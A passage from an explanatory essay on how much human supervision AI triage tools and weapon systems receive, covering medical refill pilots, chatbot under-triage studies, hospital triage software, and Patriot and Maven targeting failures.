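The first of these pilots, with the company Doctronic, shows how hard it is to interpret agreement between physicians and software. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when physicians still approved every renewal. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The figure rises to 97% under a lenient test that counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians thought so. The sample was small,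 and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't settle whether the software would be safe in the third, when physicians will check only a random sample. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentions no reports of serious safety incidents in about the first three months, but this doesn't settle the question either, because physicians could stop any dangerous renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

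The office has since tightened one of Doctronic's conditions. At first, the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions, even if nearly all of them were for a few common medicines. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250. Similarly, correct ratings of 3,000 ankle injuries would be little evidence that a triage system can rate chest pain correctly.

### What should restore closer supervision

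After a missed emergency, the hospital should put similar patients back on approval the same day. This is a precaution while it investigates, since one miss doesn't prove that the program has become worse. A program with a true miss rate of one in 2,000, which would meet the target, would still have a 78% chance of missing at least one of 3,000 emergencies. The rules should specify what evidence would end the extra approvals, which may otherwise become permanent.

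After a model update, the hospital should also require human approval again until it has tested the new version, because the earlier evidence describes the old one. When Doctronic's physicians judged 31% of the software's refusals too cautious, one of its founders said the company could tune the system to approve more. That might well improve the software, but the 91% agreement rate would no longer describe the version in use. A hospital can keep a set of past emergencies and test each new version on them before it goes live, but only if it knows about the update. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, warn that a supplier's update may change how well a system works for some groups of patients without the hospital noticing in time.

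Stored cases are less useful when the patients change. If a nearby children's hospital closes, the department will see many more toddlers than the program rated during its silent stage. The hospital should track its patients' ages and complaints and require approval again for any group that has grown well beyond the numbers it tested. Yang and colleagues would also reassess a system after a major change in how staff work, and whenever its results for one group fall below a preset limit. The response could range from more human review to suspension, depending on how serious and persistent the problem is. They also want a named person or body to have the authority to stop the system. No hospital has yet tested this proposed framework.

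Closer supervision helps only if staff can still rate patients themselves. Nurses who have spent a year watching a board may have become slower at this. Bara's scheme deals with the problem by having people regularly do delegated tasks without AI. A department could do the same by having nurses rate every patient themselves on one shift a month, which would also show how their judgement compares with the program's.

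### A scheme based on consequence, checkability and track record

Bara chooses the level from four ratings: how well defined the task is, how easily someone can check the result, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI has done on that type of task. An AI system starts as unproven on each new task, however capable it is elsewhere. A table maps these ratings to one of four tiers. In tier 1, the AI assists a person who does the work; in tier 2, a person reviews everything before it goes out; in tier 3, people check a sample afterwards; and in tier 4, the AI works alone within limits, with periodic audits.

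The ratings for checkability and track record would be useful in a hospital, but the scheme has no rating for urgency. If an error could do serious harm, the highest tier allowed is 2, even for a well-defined, easily checked task with a long record of success. Summoning the resuscitation team would therefore need approval, even though there is no time to wait for it. The scheme also reduces the AI's autonomy as soon as reviewers can't keep up, whereas the surge rule increases it. Bara's rule makes sense for a report or software, because the team can deliver it later. A department that followed that rule during the flu outbreak would add to the queue that had overwhelmed its nurse.

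Promotion takes at least three work cycles from tier 1 to tier 2, five more to tier 3 and another eight to tier 4. Cycles measure time rather than cases, so a team that produced ten items per cycle could reach tier 2 after 30 items. Even with no errors in those 30, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 10% on the error rate. At tier 3, checking starts at 20% of results. If the triage program put one hidden emergency per 1,000 patients in the slower queue, a 20% sample would include one per 5,000 patients on average. Bara presents the cycle counts and the sampling rate as reasoned estimates and has not tested them in the field. A hospital that adopts the scheme should replace them with numbers of true emergencies, and rate the urgency of each decision before looking up the tier.

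## How supervision is assigned in emergency care

Patients may encounter triage software at home, on the phone, at the hospital and, after a disaster, in the field. Hospital tools mostly advise a nurse, who then decides. Consumer chatbots advise patients directly, with no clinician supervising, even though patients have less medical knowledge than nurses.

| Point on the patient's path | What the software does | Who can correct it in time | Supervision level |
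|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom app or chatbot | Recommends home care, an appointment or the emergency department | Only the patient | Clinicians are out of the loop |
| Phone call before arrival | At most, advises the person taking the call | The nurse or dispatcher | None: a person decides |
| Hospital triage | Recommends an urgency level | The triage nurse | None: the nurse decides, with advice |
| Casualty-sorting robots, in trials | Report injuries and vital signs | Nobody during the assessment, but medics before treatment | Out of the loop for the report only |

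Strictly speaking, software that only advises has no supervision level, because it takes no action for anyone to approve or stop. At the triage desk it comes close to human-in-the-loop control, since the patient doesn't move on until the nurse enters a triage level. A chatbot's advice also has no effect until the patient follows it. But patients who need the advice usually can't tell when it is wrong, so their consent is a weak safeguard.

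### At home with a chatbot

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. The company said it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). But OpenAI also designed it to suggest how urgently users should see a clinician, which is triage.

Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They ran each case in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. The chatbot, then running on gpt-5-mini with thinking, had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing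 a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended more urgent care than needed in 65% of responses about patients who could have stayed at home, though it never recommended the emergency department for them.

The 52% error rate comes from 64 responses to only four cases, which covered two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, so the rate for ketoacidosis was 5 in 32. In another 128 responses, about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, the chatbot missed no emergencies. The study is good evidence that the January version could miss an emergency that was still developing, but it doesn't reliably show how many emergencies the product misses in ordinary use.

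The answer format also affects the measured rate of under-triage. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the original 60 cases without the 16 variations. It did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the researchers' region. On the same four emergencies, the models under-triaged 17% of the time when they answered the original prompt with a letter. When they answered a message written in a patient's own style, they under-triaged 50% of the time in free prose and 21% of the time with a single letter.

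In every free-prose error, the scorers had placed the chatbot's advice in the 24-to-48-hour category. Much of that advice told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a test was abnormal or symptoms returned. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma cases had to go to the emergency department. This evidence does not show that the chatbots triaged correctly, because the models wrote a new answer for each format and the advice may have changed along with the scoring. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also warn against treating their small clinical review as proof of safety.

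The most useful finding for supervision is that about 60% of the free-prose answers made escalation depend on information the model did not have, such as a blood sugar reading. That can be a sensible first reply in a conversation. But a triage nurse would take the reading, whereas these answers leave the patient to take it, understand it and act on it, possibly while confused from ketoacidosis.

A safeguard that works unpredictably is hard to supervise, because a patient's relative who has seen it work once cannot know when it will fail. ChatGPT Health could display a banner linking to a crisis line when a user wrote about suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with messages about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal test results. Overall,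 it appeared for four of the 14 cases of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI has changed its models since the January test. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, the free default model in June, performed about as well as the company's frontier models on OpenAI's own health tests. On 23 July, eligible US users gained the option of connecting their medical records (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Records could supply measurements that patients leave out, but more data did not solve the problem of under-triage in the version tested in January. Adding measurements and examination findings raised the chatbot's overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, yet it under-triaged 56% of the emergencies with them and 47% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

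Older symptom tools have a somewhat better record. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. None of the studies it covers reported a serious adverse event attributable to the tools. But in one study, 53% of the patients a tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have recovered or gone elsewhere, and a company with no link to a clinic cannot tell them apart from people who ignored good advice.

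With clinicians out of the loop, a serious error may go unnoticed until someone complains or sues. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes one such case from 2026, though it is an allegation and is little evidence of how often such harm occurs.

### On the phone before arrival

For *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, Hvid, Arvig and colleagues (2026) spent about 90 hours observing three Danish emergency departments and interviewed 18 nurses and doctors. At one hospital, nurses triaged patients by phone with ambulance crews before the patients arrived. At all three, an emergency department nurse was formally responsible for the triage rating once the patient arrived.

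In the study, triage continued well after someone assigned a colour. Staff filled gaps in the information they received, coordinated handovers and adjusted priorities based on experience. Much of what they relied on was never recorded, so software trained on records cannot learn it. A program that matched every recorded rating might still do only part of the work of triage.

Remote triage can speed up care without automating the decision. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*. They report that phone and video triage shortened the time to a clinician's assessment by 15% to 40% in the studies that measured it. The share of patients who left without being seen fell by 2 to 8 percentage points. Effects on the total length of a visit were inconsistent.

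If software made decisions during an emergency call, the level of supervision would depend on the decision. If it sent an ambulance by itself, the dispatcher would be on the loop, because she could recall the ambulance while it was on its way. If the software instead advised home care and ended the call, she would probably be out of the loop, since the caller might not ring back and she might not know there was anything to correct.

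### At the triage desk

The best-studied hospital tool here is TriageGO, which Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) examine in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*. When a patient arrives, the nurse records the usual information: age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, current medical problems and whether the patient came by ambulance. From these, the program estimates three risks:

- death in hospital or admission to intensive care;
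- emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision to admit or discharge the patient;
- admission to hospital for any reason.

If either of the first two risks passes a threshold, the program recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the risk of admission to recommend a level from 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation, and may choose a different level. The program addresses a weakness of the Emergency Severity Index, which, as ACEP Now (2023) points out, takes little account of the risk of a bad outcome when it separates levels 3 to 5. It would not have removed the danger for the man with the swollen ankle, because its inputs would include his diabetes but not his blood sugar.

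In the journal *NEJM AI*, Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before the tool's introduction with the 180 days afterwards, covering 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in one US health system. According to iatroX, a medical website, the share of critical-care patients whom triage identified rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, and the median time from arrival to the first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8. Even with the tool, nurses would still miss 169 of every 1,000 critical-care patients, so the department has to keep watching people in the waiting room.

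The tool also moved patients towards the faster routes for minor problems. The share rated level 4 or 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median visit became 19 minutes shorter. After adjusting for other differences between the periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those minutes to the tool. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as changes in staffing or the course of the pandemic. The tool went live at the three sites at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, which helps a little because one outside event is less likely to explain improvements at all of them.

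Levin and colleagues then estimated the financial value of the faster flow. Visits rose by 9.6% and hospital revenue by $15.4 million. Of that revenue, $12.6 million was extra operating margin if most of a department's costs stay the same however many patients it sees, but only $0.9 million was if every visit costs the same average amount. A crowded department that became 5% more efficient could afford to pay at most $66.02 per visit for such a tool under the first assumption and $4.69 under the second. An independent analysis would be useful because the cost estimates rely on an assumed profit margin and three of the eight authors list an affiliation with Danaher Diagnostics, a commercial company.

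Whatever the exact sum, the hospitals gained it by treating more patients in the same space, not by replacing the nurse, who still made every decision. A hospital that wanted to stop requiring her approval would have to justify that separately.

### What AUC measures and what it leaves out

Most studies of triage models report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who later became critically ill than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

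Ashour and colleagues pooled four studies of adults in emergency departments and found that prediction models ranked patients better than conventional triage did, with a pooled AUC of 0.874 compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for conventional triage in the same studies. The likely range for the models in a new hospital is wide, from 0.80 to 0.92. Of 14 studies of prediction models in the wider review, only one had a low overall risk of bias and six had a high risk, mostly because of weaknesses in how researchers had built and validated the models.

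A ranking becomes a decision only when someone chooses the score above which the program raises an alarm. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients are critically ill, and that a model with an AUC of 0.874 gives them and the other patients scores that follow bell curves of equal width. Using this model, a department that set the threshold to catch 90% of the critically ill would miss 50 of them and raise about 3,500 false alarms, while one that set it to catch 60% would miss 200 and raise about 800.

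The two settings call for different supervision. With 3,500 false alarms, summoning a team automatically each time would exhaust the staff, so a nurse would have to check the alarms first. With 800, the department might let the program summon help automatically, but staff would need another way to find the 200 patients the alarm missed. AUC also doesn't measure how long a nurse takes to respond, whether she notices the model's mistakes, or whether the model is well calibrated.

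The review's modelling is more useful to a hospital. Using studies that reported results at a particular threshold, the researchers calculated that AI-assisted triage might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 visits. The least favourable combination, 12 and 120, is ten false escalations for each miss avoided. Even that would be worthwhile to anyone who thinks a missed critical illness is more than ten times as harmful as a false escalation. But these figures are projections from assumed rates of illness and the models' accuracy, not counts from a working department, where nurses would accept some recommendations and reject others.

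### Mistakes that a nurse may share

A nurse is most useful as a check on the program when she is unlikely to make the same mistakes. Language models make some mistakes that she would probably catch and others that she might make herself.

The first kind appears when a model has to follow a conversation. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, and two sizes each of the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 on 425 simulated conversations based on hospital records and 50 written by clinicians. Each model rated a patient after the first four utterances, which contain the main complaint, and again at four later points. They scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, with larger penalties for larger errors.

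Given the complete written record, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.70. Every model did worse on the conversations, and reading further brought no significant improvement. When the researchers deleted later parts of the conversation, the ratings barely changed, but deleting the opening lowered agreement. The models could still list warning signs from the later parts when asked, but did not use them properly in the rating. Such a model would rate the man with the swollen ankle by his ankle, even if he mentioned his insulin ten sentences later.

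Three experienced clinicians read 50 of the simulated conversations and chose when to commit to a level. They waited longer than the models usually did, and each scored at least 0.88, while the best model scored 0.295. The models' extended reasoning was off in the main test, but turning it on helped only one of the smaller models, and only slightly. The conversations were mostly artificial, so the gap may be a different size with real patients. It is still large enough that a hospital should test a program on unfinished conversations before letting it rate patients during one. High accuracy on completed records doesn't show that a program can do this, because those records already contain the results of a nurse's questions.

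The effect of stigmatising labels is harder to supervise. Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center paired emergency patients who looked equally ill on arrival, though only one of each pair later got worse. They asked several AI models which patient to treat first, then added a detail to the record and asked again. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that, over 221,556 comparisons, describing the patient who would get worse as a frequent visitor turned the choice against them in up to 9.4% of cases. Mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording turned the choice against the patient more often than neutral wording for the same fact, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

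Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm of this kind. Results varied a lot between models, which Alexander does not name, so a hospital can't assume that its own program has or lacks the same weakness.

Human staff also tend to take frequent visitors and psychiatric patients less seriously. A nurse who sees a low rating next to "frequent visitor" may therefore find it plausible, and her approval would add little protection. The department could instead run each record through the triage system twice, with and without the label, and ask a nurse to examine the patient afresh whenever the two ratings differ. Deleting such details altogether would be cruder, since a psychiatric history is sometimes medically relevant.

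### How nurses compare

AI does not have to be perfect to match ordinary triage. In the large Californian study, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares nurses and two chatbots, both now old, with physicians' ratings of about 1,500 children. The nurses agreed with the physicians on 53.1% of the children, ChatGPT 4o on 76.1% and Grok 3 on 47.0%. The chatbots differed so much that a hospital has to compare its nurses with the version it intends to use, rather than with AI in general.

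The Becker's Hospital Review article *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a two-month study of nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals, in which a model and more than 500 nurses predicted which patients would need admission. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not make it significantly more accurate. Waiting for a nurse's approval would therefore delay the forecast and barely improve it, so a hospital could reasonably send it straight to the staff who prepare beds. This reasoning applies to predicting admission, which is a different task from judging urgency.

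The definition of an error can also make a program look better or worse than a nurse. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a language-model tool on 10,030 hospital records. The version that used only a prompt under-triaged 13.1% of patients, and the one with added rules under-triaged 29.8%. Those figures count every rating less urgent than the reference level. The Californian study judged nurses by what later happened to their patients, so its 3.3% can't be fairly compared with the 13.1%. A hospital that wants a fair comparison has to judge the tool and the nurses by the same outcomes in the same patients.

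### The sickest patients and the apparently well

The tools in that comparison did worst on the most urgent patients, for whom the case for letting the program act alone seems strongest because there is the least time for review. Among patients whose reference level was 1, the prompt-only version assigned a less urgent level to 67.1% and the version with rules to 85.1%. The prompt-only version's errors were nearly always by just one level, and level 2 patients are also seen quickly. The version with rules put 45.1% of the level 1 patients at level 3 or a less urgent level, where they might wait for hours.

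The version with rules was also more consistent. When the researchers ran 40 cases 20 times each, it assigned each case the same urgency level every time, while the other version gave its most common answer in 85% of runs. A supervisor could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy.

Cases that appear minor are also tempting to automate, because they are numerous, most can wait, and nurses are needed more elsewhere. But the asthma and ketoacidosis cases that ChatGPT Health sent home for a day or two did not look like textbook emergencies. Full automation is therefore most tempting for the cases in which a hidden emergency is hardest to detect.

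A hospital can set the level of supervision according to whether the program is raising or lowering a patient's urgency. The program may raise a patient's urgency and summon help by itself, and staff can stand the team down if the alarm is false. To lower a patient's urgency, it needs a nurse's approval. If the program relies too heavily on the first complaint or on a label, it could still fail to raise a patient's rating, but it could not on its own lower the rating below the level the nurse had chosen.

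The drawbacks look manageable. In a department with 200 visits a day, the modelled 45 to 120 extra false escalations per 10,000 visits would come to about one or two a day, and the department would miss one fewer critical illness every one to four days. If 35.4% of patients are rated level 4 or 5, as they were with TriageGO, the nurse would have 71 low ratings a day to approve. Spending an extra minute on each would take a little over an hour, and the wait would harm few of these patients. During a surge, the department could apply the surge rule described earlier instead.

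The main weakness of this arrangement is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. To limit it, the nurse should enter her own rating before seeing the program's, so that any disagreement reflects two independent judgments.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 223 studies in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*. They want clinicians to be able to review what such systems do and to keep final authority. The program could still summon help under this arrangement, as long as final authority includes the power to cancel the request. They also found that most research on these systems still takes place in benchmarks and controlled tests, so there is still little evidence for any such division of authority on a real ward.

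### When casualties outnumber medics

After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, responders faced around 250 casualties within minutes. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, runs the Triage Challenge to develop machines that could help in such events. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes the system their team used to finish fourth of 11 in the first round of the field competition.

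The robots had up to 30 minutes to find casualties, played by volunteers and mannequins, and report their condition from a distance. Nobody could intervene or touch the casualties. People were therefore out of the loop during the assessments, but the robots treated no one and did not decide who would get treatment.

Separate programs looked for signs such as heavy bleeding, laboured breathing and wounds. The team combined the programs' findings in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that emergency medicine experts helped to define. If a camera detected an amputated leg, for example, the network gave severe bleeding a high probability even when the bleeding sensor had found nothing. It could also infer signs that no sensor had measured.

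Across 20 casualties with nine findings each, the network raised correct findings from 25 to 96 out of 180, or from 14% to 53%, largely because the robots reported more findings (171 with the network and 55 without it). Wrong findings also rose, from 30 to 75. For severe bleeding, 12 reports were right and seven were wrong. These numbers are small and come from an early round, and the results exclude a third exercise because of a hardware failure.

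Filling gaps with inferred answers can be worse for a medic than leaving them blank. If bleeding is wrongly marked "absent", she may move on to another patient, when a blank entry would have reminded her to check. The display should at least distinguish what a sensor detected from what the network inferred.

In this setting, a robot's assessment should be compared with no assessment, because many casualties would otherwise wait some time for one. If ten medics each need one minute per casualty, a first look at 250 people takes 25 minutes. Robots could use the early minutes to move people with likely severe bleeding to the front of the queue. A false alarm would waste about a minute of a medic's time. A missed bleed would leave the casualty waiting behind everyone the robots had moved forward, so no robot's report should take anyone off the medics' list.

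## How supervision is assigned in weapons and air defence

Weapons made the difference between on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop control a public issue, because they leave very little time to decide and mistakes cannot be undone. In November 2012, campaigners for a ban on fully autonomous weapons published a report that classified weapons as human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or human-out-of-the-loop. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons the same week.

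Physical limits or an enemy can impose urgency in war, as when a missile is flying at a ship and the crew cannot slow it down. In other cases the attacker chooses the urgency by setting a deadline that it could move. For example, a planner who wants to hit 1,000 buildings on the first day of a war could usually hit some of them on the third day instead.

In the earlier comparison of expected losses, approval was worthwhile when it prevented more harm than the delay caused. Delay is extremely harmful when a missile is incoming, but it often does very little harm when the target is a building that will still be there next week. An argument for automatic missile defence therefore gives little support to fast approval of planned strikes. Some targets fall in between, such as a rocket launcher that may drive away in 20 minutes.

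### What the US directive requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and it does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. It classifies these weapons by what the operator does.

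| Category in the directive | What the weapon does | Nearest supervision level | Extra review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets that an operator has selected | In the loop | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets, but an operator can stop it | On the loop, if there is time | Not for certain defensive uses against equipment |
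| Other autonomous | Selects and engages targets without further intervention | Out of the loop | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |

Just Security, a law and policy journal, matches the first two categories to the loop terms in much the same way. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. Without that limit, a weapon sent to destroy any tank of one model could count as having human-selected targets.

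When a weapon needs the extra review, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before it enters service. Among other things, they check that it will complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or prompt an operator for more input. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

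Supervised weapons are exempt from the review if they defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". But a supervisor has the least time to intervene in those attacks. The directive's definition comes close to the time test, because it requires that an operator be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. However, the definition applies to the weapon's design, and a crew may have much less time than the designers assumed.

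The word "appropriate" leaves the most room for interpretation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 US government paper describing it as a flexible term, with no fixed level of human judgment for every case. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revised directive kept the phrase without making it clearer. Some flexibility is sensible, since a ship under attack and a drone searching for trucks need different rules. But a commander could claim to have exercised judgment just by choosing an area and switching the weapon on. The policy would need to specify, for each weapon, how long the operator has, what information she gets and what she can still change.

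The 2023 text was still the reference point in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill, completed by a Senate committee in June, that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. A future defence secretary could then no longer remove the phrase by rewriting a directive, but it would remain as vague as before. In July, Just Security published an argument for updating the definitions without replacing them.

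Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal Pentagon memo has since set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Ship and ground defences

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and its allies fit to ships as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, it searches the sky, tracks whatever approaches and fires if the object's speed and course meet its criteria. In manual mode, it does the same but waits for a sailor to press the fire button.

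When a ship's air-defence gun in automatic mode engages a fast missile, the crew is out of the loop, even though a sailor can order the gun to stop, as in on-the-loop control. The gun reaches only about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile at 300 metres per second covers in five seconds. Nobody can reliably notice a false target, understand the mistake and stop the gun in that time. The crew makes its real decision earlier, when it chooses automatic mode.

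Failures have occurred in both settings. In 1987, the Phalanx on the US frigate *Stark* was on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. In 1991, the gun on another US frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode when the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse enemy radar. The gun fired at the cloud, and a few rounds hit the *Missouri*, though nobody was hurt. Two incidents are too few to show which setting is safer.

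Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile defence, offers a similar choice at longer range. Its crew can let it launch at threats unless they intervene, or they can authorise each launch themselves. The right setting depends partly on what else is flying, because an object that meets the criteria is nearly always a threat in an otherwise empty sky, but could be one of the friendly aircraft that make up most of the traffic above an allied air base.

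### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the incident.

1. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at them. The computer's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were therefore very broad.
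2. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew didn't know about. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have those codes loaded.
3. The crew could not easily ask anyone else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have identified the Tornado as friendly.
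4. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They launched in self-defence, which their rules allowed.

The official summary lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters. The crew still launched the missile, so a person was in the loop. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, three minutes passed between the aircraft's classification and its destruction.

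The crew responded within the time they had and would have passed a drill that measured only speed, but they had no evidence that could contradict what the screen showed. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training did not focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry also thought that the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

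Broad criteria are especially dangerous when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose 4,000 friendly flights pass a battery for every hostile missile, and the computer misclassifies one friendly flight in 2,000 as a missile. It classifies 99.95% of friendly flights correctly but still raises two false alarms for each real one, so a crew trained to trust its alarms would be wrong two times out of three.

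There were two more incidents within weeks. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) reported that a Patriot missile killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White as he returned to his aircraft carrier. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces the article, records that the system misclassified his aircraft and that someone approved the launch. Near Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile, the same kind of weapon that the earlier crew had mistaken the Tornado for. No soldiers were injured.

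A US task force later found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. MIT Technology Review quotes the task force as saying that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But the army was using a procedure designed for those attacks in airspace full of friendly aircraft. The task force also found that the identification system had performed very poorly and that the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft.

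Narrower criteria and working radio links would have helped without slowing anyone down. The crew could also have held fire until the last moment when an interception would still work, but waiting that long would have left no chance of a second shot if the first one missed.

The problem has persisted beyond the equipment used in 2003. New Lines Magazine reports that in December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook a US fighter over the Red Sea for a Houthi missile and shot it down. Both crew members ejected safely.

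### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the US software company Palantir, helps staff plan attacks. It combines radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that Maven identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and generates possible courses of action. Maven does not fire anything itself. Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so much of it probably doesn't apply to planning software of this kind.

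The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other reports count 123 children.

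The evidence that a US missile hit the school is strong. Just Security describes footage of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval site next door on the same day, and fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. No other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the school had once been part of the naval base, but that satellite images show a wall had separated it from the base since 2015.

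Accounts of why the mistake happened rest mostly on unnamed officials and leaked findings, and broadly agree that the target data were out of date. The Decoder, citing US newspapers, reports that the images were seven years old and that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019. The analyst used a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. If the wall went up in 2015, even seven-year-old images should have shown it, which suggests that newer images alone might not have prevented the mistake.

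Three sources told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) documents that in 2025 the Pentagon had also ended a programme for limiting civilian harm. That programme called for maps of where civilians were and a closer analysis of risks before an attack.

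The role of AI is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts behind the target lists. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound would have been on a list compiled over decades. Other officials had also said AI was unlikely to be the cause. The Decoder, by contrast, reports that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

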